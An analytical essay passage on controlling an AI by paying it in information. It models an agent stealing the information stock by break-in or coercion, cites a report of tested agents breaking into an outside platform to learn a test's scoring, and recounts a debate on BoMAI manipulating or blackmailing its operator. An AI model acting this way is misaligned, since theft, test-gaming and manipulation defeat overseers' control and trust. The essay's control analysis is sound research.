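The controller could try using cryptography to make puzzles that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a short secret key into a long string that looks random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power. But Finzi and colleagues count such strings as nearly all noise for these observers, with almost no structure to learn. The puzzles that are easiest for the controller to make tend to teach the agent nothing beyond their answers.

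### Taking the stock instead of earning it

So far, the agent's only alternative to obeying has been to explore. Suppose that if it refuses, it can also take a share q of the stock by breaking into the controller's computers or forcing somebody to talk. Obeying to the end brings it all K bits, and refusing brings it qK bits plus what it learns by exploring. The controller's leverage therefore falls from K to (1 − q)K. If q is 0.4, the leverage is 600 bits, which is enough for 120 periods of obedience if the agent forgoes 5 bits in each period. If the number of bits it forgoes per period starts at 5 and doubles every ten periods, the leverage is enough for 36.

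The formula is the same if q is the probability that the agent steals everything. Its value reaches zero when the agent is sure to succeed.

The threat of theft also raises the wage. An agent that receives exactly 5 bits per period does no better by obeying than by exploring, so it loses nothing by trying to steal the stock and stands to gain 400 bits. To make obedience at least as attractive as attempting theft, the controller has to provide c ÷ (1 − q), or about 8.3 bits per period, which uses up the stock after 120 periods. Providing less would make the stock last longer but would give the agent a reason to steal it.

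A larger stock gives the controller more to offer the agent, but it also makes theft more tempting. Suppose a break-in has a 1% chance of yielding everything and takes four periods, in which the agent could have gained 20 bits by exploring. With a stock of 1,000 bits, the agent can expect only 10 bits from breaking in, so it is better off exploring. With a stock of 10,000 bits, it can expect 100, so it is better off breaking in.

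METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into an outside platform, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. They wanted this information to pass the test, so an AI can seek what people withhold from it without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

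## Monkeys and people who work, pay or suffer to find something out

Animals and people want many things besides knowledge, but psychologists have rewarded them with observations since the 1950s. These experiments show whether such rewards can motivate real minds.

### Monkeys at a window

In a 1953 experiment described in Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), the psychologist Robert Butler put rhesus monkeys one at a time into a dimly lit box with opaque walls. One wall had a yellow door and a blue door, and only the blue one would open. A monkey that pushed it could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds, and that was its only reward. The monkeys learned to open the blue door and ignore the yellow one, so they were in effect following an arbitrary rule in return for something to look at.

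A year later, Butler and Harry Harlow tested how long monkeys would keep opening the door. Most did so for many hours without flagging, according to Brown. A toy train outside the door was a strong incentive and a bowl of fruit a weaker one, according to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook illustration of the tests.

*Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys* (Moon, 1961) used the same kind of reward for pressing a bar. Sounds can also serve as rewards. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia entry on this research, describes monkeys that sat alone with two levers, one of which played 12 seconds of sound from their colony's room. Every monkey preferred that lever and switched when the experimenters moved the sound to the other one. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore an area divided into compartments.

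The view through the door kept changing, so the monkeys' persistence need not contradict the rule that a stock of information runs out. In *Species and individuals in the perceptual world of monkeys* (Humphrey, 1974), monkeys chose between a new picture and a blank white screen, and their preference for the picture usually faded within about 200 seconds, less than seven of Butler's 30-second looks. The preference revived when Humphrey changed the picture, by an amount that depended on how different the new picture seemed to the monkey. The limit on total payment in the worked example applies to a fixed stock, like a single picture. Butler didn't have to replenish his stock himself, because something was always going on in the laboratory.

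Butler also controlled the monkeys' only view out of the box, and they could not force the doors, so the box's design met two of the three conditions for a wage. In a later experiment, monkeys spent two, four or eight hours in an empty, lit box before they could open a door and look at other monkeys. The longer they had been shut in, the more often they opened it, so part of the reward was relief from a deprivation the experimenters had created.

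Pushing a door takes little effort, and a monkey alone in a box has little else to do. The tests show that a monkey will do some work to see outside, but not how much it would do at most.

Monkeys will not work for every view. Brown reports that they will not learn to open a door to look at a large dog, or to hear recordings of a monkey colony whose members are being molested. A knowledge-seeking agent would want to see the dog at least once. But the evidence on frightening sights is mixed. In *The reaction of monkeys to 'fearsome' pictures*, Humphrey and Keeble (1974) found that monkeys shown a picture that was both interesting and frightening looked at it first and avoided it only after their interest had faded. Perhaps a frightening picture is safe enough for monkeys to satisfy their curiosity before they avoid it.

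### People who accept pain

Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, asked forty people to accept pain in exchange for information. The participants first rated heat applied to the forearm. The experimenters used these ratings to set temperatures for low, moderate and high pain for each person, which averaged 38, 42 and 46°C.

Each participant then watched 96 coin flips. Before each one, the screen showed two prizes, such as 30 and 50 points, but not which prize went with which side of the coin. A participant who accepted the heat was told this, then saw the coin land and learned the amount won. A participant who refused saw the coin land but did not learn the amount. The computer added the winnings to the participant's total either way, and refusing did not shorten the wait, so the information was useless for earning money or saving time.

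Participants accepted even the high level of pain in nearly half of the trials. The stakes were very small, since the most they could expect to win was 10 Australian dollars, or about 10 cents a flip. Their willingness held steady across the experiment, but in the statistical model, each step up in pain cut the odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing) by about three quarters.

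Two other results make it hard to say that these people valued information by the number of bits. Each accepted offer resolved exactly one bit of uncertainty about the winnings, whatever the prizes were, but participants accepted more pain when the average prize was larger and when the two prizes were further apart. Raising the average prize by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.9, and widening the gap by one standard deviation multiplied them by about 2.6. An information-seeking agent would have accepted no pain to learn the result of a coin flip, because the result is noise.

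The heat was painful, but it stayed below what each person could tolerate, lasted a few seconds and carried no danger of burns. People who volunteer for a pain experiment may also mind pain less than most.

People seem less keen to find something out when they have to pay money for it. In *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024), 99 adults made 60 choices between two options, each of which paid out half the time after a 20-second wait. For about half of the participants, one option immediately showed a happy or sad face that revealed whether they had won. That option paid 40 points on average and the other paid 60, so finding out early cost about 20 points, or 2 US cents. The remaining participants chose between the same payoffs without early news. The odds of choosing the poorer option were 1.76 times as high when it came with early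 news, but the margin of error ran from 1.03 to 2.98, so the true effect could be very small. Participants also chose the poorer option less often as the experiment went on.

In *Metacognition of curiosity*, Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023) ran five similar online experiments in which 243 people could pay to turn over a card up to five seconds early. The card could win them 50 or 100 points, and an early look cost 0, 10 or 20 points. So few people paid 20 that the researchers dropped that price from one of the experiments. Participants looked early more often than they had predicted just beforehand, so people who are asked what they would give up for information may underestimate it.

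### Animals that give up food

Pigeons and other animals have to learn a lottery by experience, because experimenters cannot explain it to them. *To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option leads to food or no food after a short delay, perhaps ten seconds. One option immediately signals whether food is coming. With the other, the animal finds out only when the delay ends. The animal cannot use the signal to change the outcome.

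Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the option with the signal. Pigeons and starlings choose it even when it yields only a fifth as much food. Monkeys also like to know in advance how much water they are about to get, and Bode and colleagues cite work in which monkeys gave up part of the expected reward to find out. These sacrifices are much larger than the effort of pushing a door.

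Brain recordings suggest how such a trade is possible. Ajuwon and colleagues report that, in monkeys and humans, the midbrain dopamine neurons that represent the value of rewards such as food and water also represent the value of information. A brain that values both on one scale can trade one for the other. But the information in these experiments is nearly always about a reward, so the recordings don't show whether the animal values the knowledge itself or the prospect of the reward.

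### Other things the animals might want

Ajuwon and colleagues describe an explanation that does not require animals to want knowledge. A signal that reliably comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, while animals largely ignore the signal for no food. The informative option therefore gives the animal a small extra reward when the news is good and does little to discourage it when the news is bad. A related theory, developed from studies of people, is that we enjoy looking forward to a reward and can do so for longer if we learn early that it is coming.

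Pigeons do not seem motivated to get signals that clearly announce only bad outcomes, whereas an animal that simply wanted less uncertainty would value bad news as much as good news. But rats prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announces the food, which is hard to explain by the appeal of good news alone. Monkeys want information more when the outcome is more uncertain, while results for pigeons are mixed.

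Goldfish showed no preference for advance information. The researchers argued that conditioning, which is widespread among animals, may not be enough to produce the preference, and that some species have evolved a separate drive to reduce uncertainty. One species without the preference is weak evidence for this. Both mechanisms may well operate at once, which is consistent with the data from rats and monkeys.

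The people in the pain experiment may have had mixed motives too. They accepted more pain when the average prize was larger, which pleasant anticipation would explain. They may also have wanted relief from anxiety, since participants who scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire chose information more often when the pain was low. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire did not predict their choices. Neither questionnaire result is firm, because the experiment had only forty participants and involved many comparisons.

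None of this explains Butler's monkeys, because they were not waiting for a prize. *Stimulation Drives* suggests that they wanted stimulation and change, and that any learning was a by-product. Monkeys kept in the dark press a lever for just a flash of light, and they press it more often the longer they have been there. Monkeys also watch a film for longer if it is bright, in colour and in focus. Humphrey (1972), in *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, argues that both interest and pleasure influence what monkeys choose to look at. Interest depends largely on how much information a sight contains and fades quickly if the sight does not change, whereas pleasure depends on qualities such as colour and brightness and does not fade. The view from Butler's box could have offered both interest and pleasure.

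Brown objected more generally that researchers tended to propose an "exploratory drive" only after they had seen an animal explore, so the drive explained very little. A rat that crosses a box may want to see the far end, but it may also be dissatisfied with the near end or restless.

A controller would have to supply something different under each explanation. If the animal wants good news, it will work only for someone who has good news to give, and facts about how the world works may not interest it. If it wants relief from uncertainty, the controller can create that uncertainty by setting up an uncertain prize, then demand something in return for the answer, as the experimenters did with their coins and cards. The controller can keep doing this indefinitely, but the prize must be something the animal already cares about. If the animal wants stimulation, the controller can reward it with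 flashing lights, but only until it finds another source of light.

Experiments that offer no prize are therefore especially useful. Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, gave 27 chimpanzees in a Ugandan sanctuary one minute to explore two boxes with a video playing in each. One video showed two familiar chimpanzees together, and the other showed a chimpanzee alone. The animals watched the pair for 7.0 seconds on average and the single chimpanzee for 4.2. Thirty children aged four to six, who had half a minute and saw videos of children, watched the pair for 14.0 seconds on average and the single child for 9.7. The researchers made the solitary videos by editing the second individual out of the social ones, so the social videos may have attracted more attention partly because they contained more movement.

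In a second experiment, one box showed a video of a social interaction and the other dispensed marbles to the children or jackfruit seeds to the 16 chimpanzees. Children and male chimpanzees gave up some of these rewards to watch the video. The sacrifice was again small, as the dispenser released only four to eight seeds in each one-minute trial.

These chimpanzees were never short of food or water, took part voluntarily and could return to a forest. They watched the more popular videos for about 7 seconds in a minute, whereas Butler and Harlow's monkeys, shut in a box, kept looking out for hours. The species and the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that information is a weaker incentive when there is a good alternative.

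## Two learning systems that turn to a human when they expect to learn something

Experimenters have to infer from an animal's behaviour what it would give up for information, but the designers of a learning machine write the rule for that trade-off themselves. They can therefore work out when the machine will turn to a person and when it will stop doing so.

### A robot that can practise or ask

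*Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) describes SGIM-ACTS, a robot learner that first appeared in 2012. Throughout its training, it chooses between practising alone and asking one of three teachers for a demonstration. It sets its own goals and tries to maximise only its own progress.

The robot is a simulated arm with one joint. Fourteen numbers describe each movement: seven accelerations and their durations. The arm learns to throw a ball to a given distance and height, with a wall in the way, and to place a ball at a given angle. Placing is harder because the arm has to be almost still when it lets go.

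No people took part, and each teacher is just a stored set of demonstrations. Teacher 1 can throw, and teacher 2 is an expert at placing. Teacher 3 is just as good at placing, but the robot misreads two of the 14 numbers in its movements as their opposites. The robot can mimic a teacher by copying the movement with small variations, or emulate a teacher by trying to get the same result in its own way. Counting practice, it has seven strategies to choose from, and it rates each of them by a simple formula:

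interest = average recent progress ÷ cost

The robot measures progress by comparing how close it can get to a goal before and after an episode of training, and dividing the improvement by the number of movements it made. It keeps separate records for different kinds of result, because a teacher may help with only some of them. Practice has a cost of 1, and every strategy that involves a teacher has a cost of 2. Nguyen and Oudeyer chose these costs arbitrarily, to represent things like a teacher's time or reluctance to help.

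In 95% of episodes, the chance that the robot picks a strategy is proportional to how far that strategy's interest exceeds the lowest interest on record. In the other 5%, the robot picks at random, so that it keeps trying every strategy occasionally.

Suppose that practice has recently brought 0.3 units of progress, emulating teacher 2 0.8 units, and mimicking teacher 3 0.1 units. Dividing each by its cost gives interests of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.05. If these were the only strategies, the robot would emulate teacher 2 with a probability of 58% and practise with a probability of 42%, leaving aside its random choices. Once it has learned most of what teacher 2 can show it, the progress from emulation might fall to 0.4, and the probabilities would become 37.5% for emulation and 62.5% for practice.

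The same numbers determine how much leverage the teacher has. The robot finds a teacher more interesting than practice as long as the teacher's cost is below the ratio of the two kinds of progress. That ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, at first, and 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.3, later. So a teacher with a cost of 2 would become less interesting than practice while the robot was still learning from the demonstrations. In the experiment, the cost was only a number in the program, and no teacher asked the robot for anything in return.

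### Whether the requests fell

The robot made 8,000 movements in each run. Nguyen and Oudeyer plot how often it chose each strategy as training went on, and report that its share of autonomous learning "increases steadily" as it gains knowledge. The share of requests to teachers therefore fell. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) repeat this finding in *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*, a shorter account of the experiment.

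The robot also learned which teacher to ask. It seldom mimicked teacher 3, whose movements it misread, but it emulated teachers 2 and 3 about equally often, since both demonstrated the same results. It made little use of teacher 1 because it quickly learned to throw by itself. Towards the end it concentrated on placing the ball, where Nguyen and Oudeyer found the teachers most useful. The fall in requests probably reflects what the robot had already learned, since this shift towards harder tasks might have been expected to increase them.

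Asking for help benefited SGIM-ACTS while it kept asking, and it ended up with smaller errors than a robot that only practised or robots that only imitated one teacher. The robots that only mimicked hardly improved, because they explored so little that they kept requesting demonstrations of the same narrow range of results.

A related program, SGIM-IM, did not stop asking as smoothly. Nguyen and Oudeyer, in *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?* (2012), tested it on a simulated air hockey table over 10,000 strokes. The robot had to learn to send the puck to any chosen point on the far edge, part of which lay behind an obstacle. Teacher 1 demonstrated shots to three quarters of the edge, and teacher 2 to the hidden quarter.

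Requests rose at the beginning, when the robot's random strokes rarely hit the puck, and fell once practice began to work. They rose again in the second half of training, because practice was producing less progress and demonstrations helped the robot become more precise. Requests to teacher 2 had a small peak at around 6,500 strokes, when the robot's error had stopped falling, although Nguyen and Oudeyer would want more runs to be sure of the peak.

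This second rise follows from the rule, which compares teachers with practice. A robot that has stopped improving on its own goes back to its teachers if they still have something to show it, because it gives up little by doing so, like the agent with only one coin to study.

The designers of both programs also built in some requests to a teacher that don't depend on how much the program expects to learn. SGIM-ACTS chooses a strategy at random in 5% of episodes, and six of its seven strategies involve a teacher. If it picks evenly, these random choices lead it to ask a teacher in about 4% of episodes, whatever it has learned. SGIM-IM never lets the probability of any strategy, including asking a teacher, drop below 10%.

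### What the cost stands for

Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, reviews a dozen years of this work and restates the rule:

motivation = κ × progress

Nguyen calls κ (kappa) the cost of the strategy, and says it represents the availability of teachers and their willingness to interact with the robot. The 2012 rule divides progress by κ, but this one multiplies by it. If κ were a cost, the new formula would favor teachers with a higher cost, so it makes sense only if κ is higher for teachers who are more available. The printed formula for the air hockey robot also multiplies progress by a cost that is higher for teachers, although Nguyen and Oudeyer describe that cost as a penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the cost reduced the robot's requests.

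On either reading, whether the robot keeps turning to a teacher depends on how much the teacher helps it progress and how easy the teacher is to reach. Nguyen treats other people as "sources of information" for the learner. Under this approach, the robot has no reason to stay with a teacher who has run out of things to teach. In one experiment that Nguyen cites, a teacher kept repeating the same few demonstrations, but the robot learned just as well as it did with a more varied teacher because it switched to other strategies.

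Nguyen also reports on SGIM-PB, a later learner that can ask a teacher how to break a task into steps. On a physical robot arm, it imitated its teachers mostly at the beginning and later preferred to explore by itself. Nguyen wants future learners to have other motives for dealing with teachers, based on communication and emotion. Such motives might keep a robot in contact with people after it had stopped learning from them, but the present rule includes none.

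Other robots use different rules to decide when to ask. Nguyen reports that Chernova and Veloso's learner asks when it is not confident about what to do, and Kulak and Calinon's decides by how much it expects to learn from a demonstration. BoMAI, a purely theoretical agent, also decides when to turn to a human by how much it expects to learn.

### A reward-seeker with a human explorer

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. A human operator reads its output and gives the rewards. In most episodes, BoMAI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its most probable hypothesis about the world.

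In the remaining episodes it explores, and then a second person, the mentor, chooses all of its actions. A random draw at the start of each episode decides whether the mentor takes over. The probability is:

p = min(1, η × IG)

IG is the information the agent expects to gain, both about the world and about how the mentor acts, from an episode the mentor controls. The designers choose η (eta), a positive constant. If η is 0.1 per bit, the probability that the mentor takes over is 100% when the agent expects to gain 10 bits or more, 30% when it expects 3 bits, and 1% when it expects 0.1 bits.

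BoMAI never explores by its own methods. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a fuller version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain that asking a person how to explore avoids the problem of getting an agent to explore safely.

### Why the mentor's turns die out

The Limited Exploration Theorem puts a ceiling on the mentor's role. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities in successive episodes, then:

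E[p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …] ≤ η × Ent(w) ÷ w(truth)

Ent(w) is the entropy of the agent's prior, which has to be finite. The prior must also include the truth. In the formula, w(truth) is the probability the agent initially gives to the correct combination of how the world works and how the mentor acts. Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem in four steps:

1. Since p is never more than η × IG, p² is never more than η × p × IG.
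2. The product p × IG is what the agent expects to learn from the mentor in the episode, allowing for the chance that the mentor doesn't take over. It can't be more than what the agent expects to learn from the episode altogether, because the expected gain from an episode without the mentor is never negative.
3. Over all episodes, those expected gains add up to no more than the entropy of the prior, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they did in the worked example. By the agent's own reckoning, the expected sum of the squares is therefore at most η × Ent(w).
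4. That reckoning is an average over all the worlds and mentors the agent considers possible, and the true combination contributes a share of w(truth). Since no combination contributes a negative amount, the true one can contribute no more than the whole. Dividing by w(truth) gives the limit for the real world.

With an entropy of 100 bits and an η of 0.1, the agent expects the squares to add up to at most 10. Each episode in which the mentor has at least an even chance of taking over adds at least 0.25 to that sum, so the agent expects at most 40 such episodes in its whole life. The guarantee for the real world is much weaker, because this limit has to be divided by the probability the agent initially gave the truth. If that probability was one in a thousand, the limit is 40,000 episodes. The division is needed because expected gains can add up to more in one particular world than they do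 on average, as in Lattimore and colleagues' example.

Under the theorem, the agent could keep consulting the mentor forever, though more and more rarely. Suppose the probability of consulting the mentor is 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The squares of these probabilities add up to about 1.6, which the theorem could allow, but the probabilities themselves add up to infinity, so the mentor would never stop getting turns. The mentor could expect about seven turns in the first thousand episodes and only seven more in the next 999,000.

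The probability that the mentor takes over can rise for a time instead of falling in every episode. An observation that rules out the agent's leading hypothesis can leave the agent with more to learn than before, as when the object turned out not to be in box 1.

Cohen and colleagues regard the mentor's shrinking role as an advantage. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. That result would be less impressive if exploration were unlimited, because a human would still be doing part of the work. They point out that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor. Once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, they could even dismiss the mentor, but they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

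The theorem counts against trying to control an AI through what it has yet to learn. The mentor fully controls the agent during an exploratory episode, but the agent hands over control only in proportion to what it expects to learn, so these episodes become rare sooner when the mentor teaches better.

BoMAI defers to the mentor according to a random draw built into its design, so it does not choose this arrangement or bargain over it. The theorem limits how often it defers. A mentor who refused to explore until BoMAI did something in return would have no leverage, because BoMAI values only the current episode's reward and not information for its own sake.

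### Manipulating the operator

The operator is more exposed than the mentor, because the operator's judgement determines the reward. In the forum discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the post that introduced BoMAI, Wei Dai objected to describing the agent as "benign". Dai argued that as the agent approached perfect knowledge, it would hack the operator's mind, if that was possible, to get the maximum reward.

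The post's author agreed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator, but replied that such a failure would not be a catastrophe. The author reasoned that the agent has no aims beyond the reward for the current episode, so people could change the arrangement and try again. For example, a second person could watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and end the episode if any appeared. Another commenter concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than hacking its operator. The author accepted that too, but expected hacking a person to be harder than most tasks.

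Dai was not satisfied and argued that, instead of using hypnosis, the agent might persuade the operator to adopt a world view that called for generosity towards it, which the operator might then spread. Blocking one kind of manipulation after another would also give the agent more chances to hit on a disastrous one. The author doubted that an agent that wasn't aiming for such harm would cause it by accident. Both positions rest on guesses about how easily a very capable system could change a person's mind, which the theorems do not settle.

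The discussion concerned an earlier version of the design. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* records that the authors replaced several of its assumptions before publishing the paper in February 2020. But a human operator still gives the reward in the published version, so the objection still applies. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concedes that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that these will be correct only so far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. It suggests that operators ask in the next episode for the best argument against the previous answer, so that they become better judges over time. It takes blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause harm unless it got a high reward, but considers such a threat hardly credible because the agent could carry it out only through the operator, who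 could do nothing.

All of this manipulation is for reward, and the exploration rule adds no further motive. The draw happens before an episode begins, and BoMAI's objective doesn't include later episodes, so it gains nothing by making the mentor's next turn more or less likely. In the same forum discussion, the author explained that a human mentor does the exploring because an agent with insatiable curiosity would have to try killing everyone to see what happened.

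### Asking for the sake of the answers

Designers can also reward an agent directly for getting answers. In *Asking for Knowledge (AFK)*, an experiment from 2022, software agents moved through simple simulated worlds, looking for things such as a particular person's toy. They could ask short questions of an oracle, a program with a list of facts, many of them irrelevant. The AFK agent earned a bonus whenever an answer gave it new information related to its task.

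In a task where the agent had to open the right box on the first try, the AFK agent succeeded every time. An agent that could not ask questions succeeded about half the time. So did an agent that could ask but received no bonus, because it learned not to ask. Besides the bonus, the AFK agent had a notebook for related facts and a mechanism that limited its questions to words in the notebook. When any one of the three was removed, it did no better than chance.

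In a larger, text-based world, agents sometimes kept asking questions just to collect the bonus. SGIM-ACTS avoids this because an answer counts only if it improves the robot's skill, and BoMAI does because it gets no reward for exploring. An agent that valued new facts for their own sake, as the bonus-seekers in effect did, would keep consulting people for longer, but mainly as sources of facts.

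### Two ways to outgrow a teacher

SGIM-ACTS ran in a simulator, and its behaviour could have turned out differently, as it did at the air hockey table. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to consider every possible computable world, but its limit on exploration holds in any world its prior allows.

The robot can always practise, so it asks a teacher for help less often when practice works as well as teaching. BoMAI has no such alternative, because only the mentor explores, but the mentor's turns still become rare. Being the only teacher is therefore not enough to keep a learner dependent once it has learned most of what that teacher can teach.

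The two systems also judge their teachers differently. The robot goes by recent progress, so a teacher who had been useless for a while and then learned something worth showing could demonstrate it only after the robot chose them at random. BoMAI goes by whether it expects to learn enough, so it may turn to a mentor it has never consulted.

In the worked example, the mentor stayed useful by making new discoveries, and a large enough flow of them kept the agent obedient indefinitely. With BoMAI, this would not work for long if the agent's initial hypotheses already covered the ways those discoveries might change the mentor's actions, because everything the agent could expect to learn from them would be part of the finite entropy it started with. The theorem would cover any mentor except one who behaved in a way that none of the agent's hypotheses allowed for.

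## Apprentices who are paid in knowledge

A teacher whose pupil will outgrow her can respond by teaching more slowly, a remedy BoMAI's mentor lacks. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2013) work out how slowly she should teach to maximize her profit.

In the model, an expert has a fixed stock of general-purpose knowledge, which she can teach at no cost and as fast as she likes. The novice produces more as he learns more, but he starts with no cash and cannot borrow. He can leave whenever he wants and keep what he has learned. Since no court will enforce a promise to pay or teach later, the two can rely only on immediate swaps of knowledge for money. If either one breaks the arrangement, they stop dealing with each other.

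An expert who teaches a novice everything on the first day gives him no reason to give her anything afterwards. Instead, she teaches him enough to earn some money, takes what he earns in exchange for a little more knowledge, and repeats this until he knows everything she does. Garicano and Rayo prove that her most profitable plan leaves him with none of his earnings until training ends. Teaching him more is better for her than letting him keep money, because it makes him more productive sooner.

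### The 1/e rule

Garicano and Rayo divide time into periods, but the calculation is simpler if time runs continuously. Let a fully trained novice produce output worth 1 per year, let r be the interest rate at which both people discount the future, and let T be the length of training in years.

Once trained, the novice keeps output of 1 a year forever, which is worth 1/r to him at that point. At an earlier time t he still has to wait T − t years, so the prize is worth only e^(−r(T−t)) ÷ r. If he left at time t instead, he would go on producing at his current level, y(t), which is worth y(t) ÷ r. He therefore stays only if:

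y(t) ≤ e^(−r(T−t))

The expert takes his output, so she wants it to be as high as possible and keeps him exactly at this limit. Her profit, discounted to the start of training, is:

∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) × e^(−r(T−t)) dt = T × e^(−rT)

The novice's output grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks its value, so its discounted value is e^(−rT) at every moment of the training. A longer training gives the expert more years of payment but makes each year worth less. Her profit is highest when its slope, (1 − rT) × e^(−rT), is zero, which happens at T = 1/r. Training therefore lasts 20 years at 5% interest and 10 years at 10%.

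With T = 1/r, the novice's starting output is 1/e (about 37%) of full output, whatever the interest rate. The expert gives the novice this first batch of knowledge for free because the novice can't yet pay for it. Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule" in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (2017).

The table compares four lengths of training at a 5% interest rate. Gains are in years of full output, and the whole stock of knowledge is worth 20 years.

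| Length of training | Novice's starting output | Expert's gain | Novice's gain | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everything taught at once) | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 years | 61% | 6.1 | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 37% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 40 years | 14% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.9 |

The lost output is pure waste, since the expert could teach everything on the first day and holds back only because she would earn nothing by it. Under her best plan, she and the novice each get 37% of what the knowledge could have produced, and the other 26% is lost.

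Garicano and Rayo find that patient people waste more. A patient novice will wait longer for the knowledge, so the expert loses less by spreading out the lessons. A patient expert also cares more about the extra years of payment. In continuous time the loss is 26% of the knowledge's value at any interest rate, but that value is larger when people are patient.

The expert's leverage falls throughout the training. On the first day of the 20-year plan, learning everything that remains at once would be worth 12.6 years of full output to the novice. Halfway through, it would be worth 7.9 years, and at the end it would be worth nothing.

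A novice who arrives knowing a lot is hard to keep for the same reason. Garicano and Rayo note that a novice who can already produce more than 1/e (about 37%) of full output gets no free knowledge. His training lasts ln(1/y₀) ÷ r years, where y₀ is his output on arrival as a share of full output and r is the interest rate. At 5% interest, that is about 10 years if he starts at 60% of full output and about 2 years if he starts at 90%.

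Garicano and Rayo's main example is a joint venture that the French company Danone formed in 1996 with Wahaha, a Chinese maker of milk drinks that wanted to learn Danone's technology. By 2007 Wahaha could make all the drinks itself, and Danone accused it of selling them through a parallel organisation. Danone owned 51% of the venture, but it lost its court cases in China. In 2009 it settled for $300 million, and Wahaha kept the trademark. Garicano and Rayo think Danone should have made it harder for Wahaha to leave from the start, for instance by securing the trademark.

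They also analyse an expert who controls an asset the novice needs, such as a factory or trademark. If he can produce only half as much without it, she can charge him half of his output as rent forever, even after he has learned everything. She also has less reason to delay teaching him, so at 5% interest the best training lasts 10 years instead of 20. A controller might do something similar with an observatory that an AI could not replace, because the observatory would keep producing new observations after the AI had read the whole archive.

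### Hard work and slow lessons

An apprentice can also work harder in return for knowledge. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2018) models an expert who chooses how much effort to demand. Effort is efficient when the burden of a little more work on the apprentice would equal the value of what it produced. The expert demands more than this at every moment until the last.

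Her reason is that she pays for effort with knowledge, which costs her little early on. Knowledge makes the apprentice more likely to leave, but also more productive for the rest of his training. For menial work that does not use what he is learning, the marginal cost of his effort is T/t times what it produces, or less if he is already working as hard as he can. Here T is the length of the apprenticeship and t is the time he has served. In a 20-year apprenticeship, the marginal hour of work costs him twice its value after 10 years, a third more than its value after 15, and exactly its value at the end.

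Training in this case still lasts 1/r years. Training is shorter when the work uses the apprentice's knowledge, because an expert who is working him hard gains more by teaching him. In one of Fudenberg and Rayo's examples, training takes 10.5 years, compared with 20 if the apprentice did only menial work. If a regulator limited his effort to the efficient level for a fully trained worker, the expert would extend training to 12.3 years. A rule against overwork could therefore keep some apprentices in training for longer.

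Fudenberg and Rayo's evidence is mostly anecdotal. Apprentices of the sushi chef in the film *Jiro Dreams of Sushi* train for about ten years and massage octopus for 40 to 50 minutes a batch, long after they must have mastered it. But long hours have other explanations. Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo point out in *Working to learn* (2021) that hard work may speed up learning and help employers screen novices.

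They also drop the assumption that the novice can absorb any amount of knowledge instantly. Training then has two phases. In the first, the master teaches as fast as the novice can learn, and the novice does better than he would by leaving. In the second, the master teaches just enough to stop him from leaving. They compare this to a doctorate, where students take intensive courses first and later do more teaching and laboratory work.

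If the novice has good alternatives at the start, for example because several masters want him, the fast phase is longer and the slow phase shorter. But the slow phase never disappears, even when competition leaves the master with no profit. Such a novice at first earns more in wages than he produces, so he is in effect borrowing from the master. Since he can't commit to repaying, the master holds back some knowledge to keep him until he has repaid the debt.

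The novice prefers this to shorter training because it gives him a steadier income. An AI that values only knowledge has no such preference. But it would still need electricity and computers while it learned, and if the controller supplied them on credit, the AI might likewise accept slow lessons in return.

Fudenberg and Rayo also consider an expert who can withhold a certificate that raises what the apprentice can earn elsewhere. The more the certificate is worth, the sooner the expert finishes teaching and the longer she keeps the trained apprentice working to get it. For an AI, the nearest equivalent might be permission to use a network that only the controller can open.

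### Teachers who fear their pupils

So far the expert has lost nothing when the novice left except the chance of further payment. Garicano and Rayo also consider an expert who suffers as the novice learns, such as a firm that is training a future competitor. Let h be her loss for each unit the novice produces, both during training and afterwards. In continuous time, the best length of training becomes:

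T = 1 ÷ (r × (1 − h))

If interest is 5% and a teacher loses half a unit for each unit her apprentice produces, she makes the training last 40 years, instead of the 20 she would choose without that loss, and starts him at 14% of full output. Her gain falls from 7.4 years of full output to about 1.4. As her loss for each unit he produces approaches one unit, the length of the training grows without limit. If the loss is above one unit, she does best to teach him nothing.

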